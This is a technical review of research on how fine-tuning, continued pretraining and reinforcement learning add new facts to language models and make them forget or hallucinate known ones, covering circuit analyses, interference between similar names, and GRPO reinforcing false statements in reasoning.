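Developers keep changing a model's weights after pretraining. They may continue pretraining on new text, fine-tune the model on questions with approved answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours those that earn a reward. All of these methods can add facts to a model, but they can also make it answer wrongly about facts it used to recall.

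### Adding invented people to finished models

Ou and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on biographies of 50,000 people. Each biography gave a birth date, city, major, university and company. The researchers made up all of these attributes and four fifths of the names. The other names belonged to celebrities on Wikipedia, whom the models had probably encountered before. Some people appeared once in the text and others up to 27 times. The biographies came to about 10 million tokens, and training went through them 7 to 25 times, depending on the model.

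The models consistently recalled more of the made-up facts about celebrities than about people with invented names. They also did better on people who appeared often in the training data. To test whether the circuits for rare people were worse, Ou and colleagues ran each group's circuits on the other group. A circuit found with people who appeared only once did about as well on people who appeared often as a circuit found with that group. The circuits for people who appeared often did poorly on rare people, as did the circuits for rare people.

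Ou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are about equally capable, and that recall depends on how well the model represents the subject. For rarely mentioned people, the mover heads may be in place while the subject's vector contains too little information for them to extract. Errors about these people would then be failures of enrichment, as Yu and colleagues suggested for their early-site errors.

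### Circuit entropy

The researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits at successive checkpoints and measured how far each circuit depended on a few edges. They first turned the edge scores S(e) into shares that sum to one, then computed the entropy of those shares:

$$P(e) = \frac{|S(e)|}{\sum_{e'} |S(e')|}, \qquad H = -\sum_{e} P(e) \ln P(e)$$

A circuit with four equally important edges has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. If one edge has 0.85 of the total importance and the other three have 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.59. Lower entropy means that importance is concentrated in fewer edges.

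Entropy fell throughout training in all four models, quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown came at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the two larger models, where an epoch is one pass through the biographies. Around the same points, the circuits' edges also began to converge more slowly on those of the final circuit. Ou and colleagues call the first period formation and the second optimisation. In their account, training establishes the important connections during formation and then improves what they compute.

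The early fall in entropy is hard to interpret. Before a model has learned any of the new facts, it has no recall for a circuit to support, and the edge scores may be little more than noise spread over thousands of edges. If so, entropy would fall as soon as the model learned anything.

A test on GPT-2 Small gives better evidence that the circuit's layout matters. The researchers took the circuit's edges at four moments: the start, just before the turning point, just after it, and the end. They then ran each layout alone with the weights from every checkpoint. All four layouts improved during optimisation but not during formation. By the end, the two later layouts scored 54% higher on Hit@10, on average, than the two earlier ones.

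All four layouts ran with the same weights at each checkpoint, so the difference must come from the choice of edges. It is less clear how much of the difference arose at the turning point, because the average combines the layout from just before that point with the one from the start, when the model knew none of the new facts.

### Extraction before enrichment

In both GPT-2 models, the share of mover heads in the circuits rose from almost zero during formation, while the share of relation heads fell. Both changes happened mainly in the middle and later layers, and the shares then levelled off. The circuits also came to use more of the edges that start in those layers and fewer of the edges that start in the early layers.

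Ou and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to extract facts in its middle and later layers and then enriches its representations of subjects in the lower layers. They note that recall kept improving after the layout and the mix of heads had stabilised. During the same period, the logit lens began to show the right answer at the final position well before the last layer.

The evidence is more direct for the first half of this order than for the second. Once the layout is stable, recall could improve because the subject vectors become richer or because the same mover heads copy the right attribute more accurately. An answer that appears earlier at the final position is consistent with either explanation. Researchers could test between them by measuring the attributes in the subject's own vector at each checkpoint, as Geva and colleagues did for finished models.

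The count of mover heads has a weakness too, because it does not reflect the size of each head's effect. Ou and colleagues used the same tenfold ratio that Chughtai and colleagues used to identify subject heads, so a head that contributes 0.02 from the subject and 0.001 from the relation counts as much as one that contributes 2.0 and 0.1.

When the researchers then trained GPT-2 Small on a second set of new biographies, more than 60% of the edges in its circuits changed. Replay, which mixes in some of the earlier biographies, preserved more of the old circuit. They take this as a sign that a model can reactivate knowledge it seems to have forgotten. But the experiment tracked which edges the circuits contained, and Tigges and colleagues found that a circuit can replace its heads without losing its function. The 60% figure therefore does not measure how many facts the model forgot.

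### Old facts lost within a few hundred steps

To measure forgetting directly, Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had learned the attributes of 64,000 people on biographies of new people only. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. With longer fine-tuning, the model eventually learned about the new people.

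The loss on the original people rose to near the no-knowledge baseline of 6.8 nats, but accuracy stayed above zero, so the model still recalled some of their attributes. Both can happen because the loss is an average. A model that gives the right value a probability of 0.9 for 26% of the people and 0.0001 for everyone else has an average loss of about 6.8, the same as a model with no information about any of them. It may also be confidently wrong about the people whose attributes it doesn't recall.

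Fine-tuning itself did not cause the collapse. In another experiment, the model had seen a small group of people often during pretraining and the rest of a population of 128,000 rarely. Fine-tuning on the rarely seen people raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the rapid loss that fine-tuning on new people caused. Zucchet and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty with new people to the model's existing overconfidence about them, which training has to correct before it can teach their real attributes.

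Replaying the original biographies reduced the final loss of knowledge and helped the model recover, but it did not prevent the initial drop.

Training on new people might damage recall by disturbing the attention patterns it depends on, or by adding entries to the MLPs that corrupt old ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 4,000 new people, the heads' attention to names and to the surrounding text hardly changed, which is evidence against the first explanation.

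To test the second, they trained a single MLP with 256 hidden neurons and no attention. It learned to match each of 8,192 random vectors, which stood in for names, to one of 30 values. When they then trained it on new pairs, it lost the old ones much as the language model had, and replay again helped only partly. This shows that rapid forgetting does not require a change in attention. It is weaker evidence about where forgetting happens in a transformer, which has both attention and MLPs.

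### Fine-tuning on facts a model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied the same problem in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using questions about real people, places and works. They first had to establish which answers the model already knew. For each question they used ten different prompts, each with four worked examples, and recorded the model's most likely answer along with 16 sampled ones. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

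- Highly known: the most likely answer was right with every prompt.
- Maybe known: it was right with some prompts.
- Weakly known: it was never right, but some sampled answers were.
- Unknown: no answer was right.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. As it went on to fit the unknown examples, accuracy fell. The table gives test accuracy after fine-tuning on a single group, both at the best stopping point and after 50 epochs:

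| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test facts, early stop | All test facts, 50 epochs | Highly known test facts, early stop | Highly known test facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

In the last row, which is the clearest case, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt, after long training on unknown facts. Training on weakly known facts also did considerable damage. Training on maybe-known facts gave a higher overall score than training on the best-known facts, mainly because it helped the model answer similar uncertain questions.

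A simple linear formula described the relationship well when the researchers mixed known and unknown facts:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\, \frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\, \frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

N is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has fitted so far. If half the examples are unknown and the model fits them all, the formula gives 36.4%. If it fits only the known half, it gives 40.6%. This explains why stopping early helped, and why removing the unknown examples made almost no difference when training stopped early but a large one when it continued.

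These tests measure only behaviour. A model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning may have lost the fact, or it may still store the fact but no longer use it.

### Overlapping names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer models and tried to locate the damage by freezing some of the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts that were not in the training data. The table shows its accuracy when training could change only some of the weights:

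| Weights that training could change | New facts learned | Known facts used in training | Known facts held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| MLPs only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Changing only the MLPs caused the same forgetting as changing all the weights, so forgetting does not require changes to the attention weights. This intervention, on a transformer that had learned real facts, supports the conclusion Zucchet and colleagues drew from their toy MLP. The first row shows less about forgetting because, with only the attention weights free to change, the model learned almost none of the new facts and so had few new facts to confuse with the old ones.

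Kaplan and colleagues changed the names in invented facts and found that names resembling real ones caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts. Random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42", caused almost none, even with a million new facts. The experiment tested two possible explanations for the damage, and neither fits the result. If the model lacked capacity and new facts replaced old ones, or if fine-tuning taught it to give an answer whether or not it had one, the random identifiers should have caused damage too.

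Kaplan and colleagues propose that new facts interfere with old ones when their subjects have similar representations. The associative memory that Nichani and colleagues analysed can illustrate this. Storing a new pair adds a multiple c of the product of the answer's vector u_new and the subject's vector e_new to the matrix W. For an old subject e_old, the output then changes by

$$\Delta W\, e_{\text{old}} = c\,(e_{\text{new}} \cdot e_{\text{old}})\, u_{\text{new}}$$

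If the two subjects' vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, the old subject gets 60% of the push towards the new answer, compared with 2% if the dot product is 0.02. In one of Kaplan and colleagues' examples, a model that had learned that an invented city, "Bergadena", is in Greece began to give wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. Overlap of this kind could therefore create new confident errors as well as weaken correct answers.

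The same researchers reduced the damage with self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy of it, and then trained on all the facts with a penalty for departing from the copy's output probabilities. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 percentage points from its peak, compared with 15 in ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 15,000 ordinary instructions, which contain facts only incidentally, self-distillation cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

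### Facts that survive fine-tuning

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found evidence that some of the facts a model fails to recall are still stored in it. They used continued pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,000. In some runs, they replaced the fine-tuning questions about one attribute with questions about people the model had never seen. When they did this for birth year, accuracy on the test group's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

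The damage depended more on the wording of the questions than on their meaning. In a separate experiment with reasoning questions, training on unknown facts reduced performance by 25.6% on questions of the same type, by 16.6% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but very different words.

The researchers then fine-tuned a model almost entirely on unknown people and added questions about known ones only at the end. When known people made up 20% of the data, the model was almost as accurate on the test people as one fine-tuned only on known people. Shuffling the same questions together gave considerably lower accuracy. The test people appeared in neither part of the fine-tuning data, so the final questions could not have retaught the model their attributes. The model must have kept those facts while it was being fine-tuned on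 unknown people.

At least some of what looks like forgetting is therefore a failure to use stored facts. That share may change with longer training, since most of these runs lasted only three epochs and Gekhman and colleagues saw the worst damage after 50.

Dang and colleagues attribute the failures to attention. In the models trained on unknown people, later layers attended less to the name in the question, and this attention was lower where errors were more common. To test whether the drop in attention caused the errors, they penalised changes in the output of every attention layer during fine-tuning. Errors became much less common on the affected attribute and on questions about real facts.

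On the questions about real facts, however, attention to the subject fell even further with the penalty than without it, so stronger attention to the subject cannot explain the improvement there. The penalty also limited changes in the information that heads copied, which may explain the improvement instead.

### New mover heads and stable attention

Ou and colleagues saw mover heads appear as models learned about new people, whereas Zucchet and colleagues found that attention hardly changed. Differences between the experiments could explain much of this discrepancy.

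One difference is what the models had already learned. The GPT-2 models had been trained on web text and had probably never needed to recall hundreds of cities and companies from names in this kind of biography. The model that Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned had already spent 16,000 steps on exactly that task, so its attention heads could treat the new people as they had treated the old ones. In another experiment, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model from random weights on eight groups of people in turn. Its attention patterns kept improving from group to group, and they were less stable than in ordinary training but fairly stable towards the end. Attention may therefore change while the heads are forming and then settle.

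The text would have the same effect. Zucchet and colleagues kept the sentence templates and changed only the people. GPT-2 was given new templates as well as new people, so it also had to learn which words in the templates indicate an employer or a city.

The studies also used different measures. Zucchet and colleagues tracked average attention weights, while Ou and colleagues classified heads by their effect on the logits. Under the second measure, a head can become a mover head without any change in its attention. For example, a head might always give the name an attention weight of 0.6. At first, the information it copies from the name changes the answer's logit by 0.1, and the information from the relation words changes it by 0.05. The name's effect is only twice as large, so the head counts as a mixture head. If the MLPs then add the person's employer to the name's vector, the name's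 effect might grow to 1.0 with the same attention weight. That is 20 times the effect of the relation words, so the head becomes a mover head.

If many heads in GPT-2 changed this way, the rise in mover heads would partly reflect enrichment, and the claim that extraction forms first would be weaker. Nobody has settled this by applying both measures to the same checkpoints.

The stable attention is harder to reconcile with the results of Dang and colleagues, who also measured attention to names. They compared a model fine-tuned on unknown people with one fine-tuned on known people, and training on known people raises attention to names. Part of the "decline" from training on unknown people may therefore be a smaller increase. Their model also had to adapt from biographies to questions, unlike the model of Zucchet and colleagues.

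Even a real decline in attention could begin in the MLPs rather than in the attention heads. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, training only the MLPs left the attention weights fixed, but the attention patterns could still shift because heads compute them from a residual stream that the MLPs have altered. Ferrando and colleagues showed that changing a subject's vector can reduce later heads' attention to that subject. Corrupted entries in the MLPs could thus cause both the errors and the weaker attention. It remains unexplained why attention did not weaken in the model of Zucchet and colleagues, which also lost many of its facts.

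### Rewarding an answer and everything before it

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it generates itself. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) examines what happens when that text contains false statements. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the reward often depends only on the final answer.

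They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method that compares several attempts at the same question. If attempt i receives the reward r_i, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are over all attempts at that question. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage applies to the reasoning as well as to the answer. In the researchers' example, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest", but its reasoning includes the statement that Everest is in Arizona. The model retracts the statement before it answers, yet training reinforces it along with everything else.

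A correct attempt gets the most reinforcement when correct attempts are rare. With rewards of 1 and 0 and eight attempts at a question, a single correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.65, while each of seven correct attempts has an advantage of only 0.38. False statements in an attempt that answers a hard question correctly by luck should therefore receive the most reinforcement.

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families, the largest with 30 billion parameters. One set of questions covered general trivia. The other covered stories and articles that the models had first learned through continued pretraining and could not consult when answering. The researchers used another language model to extract false statements from correct attempts and check them against the stories or the web. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained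 a false statement.

They turned each false statement h into a multiple-choice question in which the statement was one of four options. Its memorisation score is the model's average recall at checkpoints after the statement received its reward, minus its recall just before:

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j(h) - a_0(h)$$

Here a is 1 if the model chooses the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. If a model doesn't choose the statement before the reward but chooses it at three of four later checkpoints, the score is 0.75.

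Recall of rewarded false statements rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. For false statements about questions the models never trained on, it rose by only 0.17 points. The increase for rewarded statements appeared in all six models and on both sets of questions. It was generally larger for harder questions, as the advantage calculation would predict.

Retraction made almost no difference in the trivia experiments, where every model's retracted statements scored within 0.18 points of those it had let stand. Training also made the models less likely to reject the false options. When the researchers replaced one option with "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training with the reward than before.

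The effect lasted through a second epoch of training. On the questions about stories, a common penalty for moving too far from the starting model reduced the effect by only 0.52 points on average.

### What a multiple-choice question can detect

Choosing a statement from a list is easier than producing it. A model that picks "Arizona" from four options might never write it in answer to an open question. Atmakuru and Goyal use their scores to measure change, not as rates of false answers. As a further check, they tracked the log probability of each false statement given the question, with no options listed. It rose sharply after the reward, while statements from untrained questions showed no comparable rise.

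In a sample of 200 multiple-choice trivia questions, only 39 included the true answer among the options, so the rest could not test whether a model would choose the falsehood over the truth. On those 39, the model chose the true answer 27 times before the first epoch and 15 times after it, while its choices of the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the false statements can displace correct answers.

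The comparison group also leaves some doubt about the role of the reward. The false statements for the untrained questions earned no reward, but the models also never practised on those questions, and practice alone might make related statements more familiar. False statements from unsuccessful attempts at the trained questions would make a closer comparison, because training discourages those statements.

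Atmakuru and Goyal tested only behaviour and did not trace a circuit. The MLPs may have stored a new association between Everest and Arizona, or later components may have begun to give more weight to a candidate answer that was already present. Either change could produce the same multiple-choice scores. If training did store the association, the falsehood may not appear anywhere in the pretraining text, so searching that text for the source of the error could find nothing.
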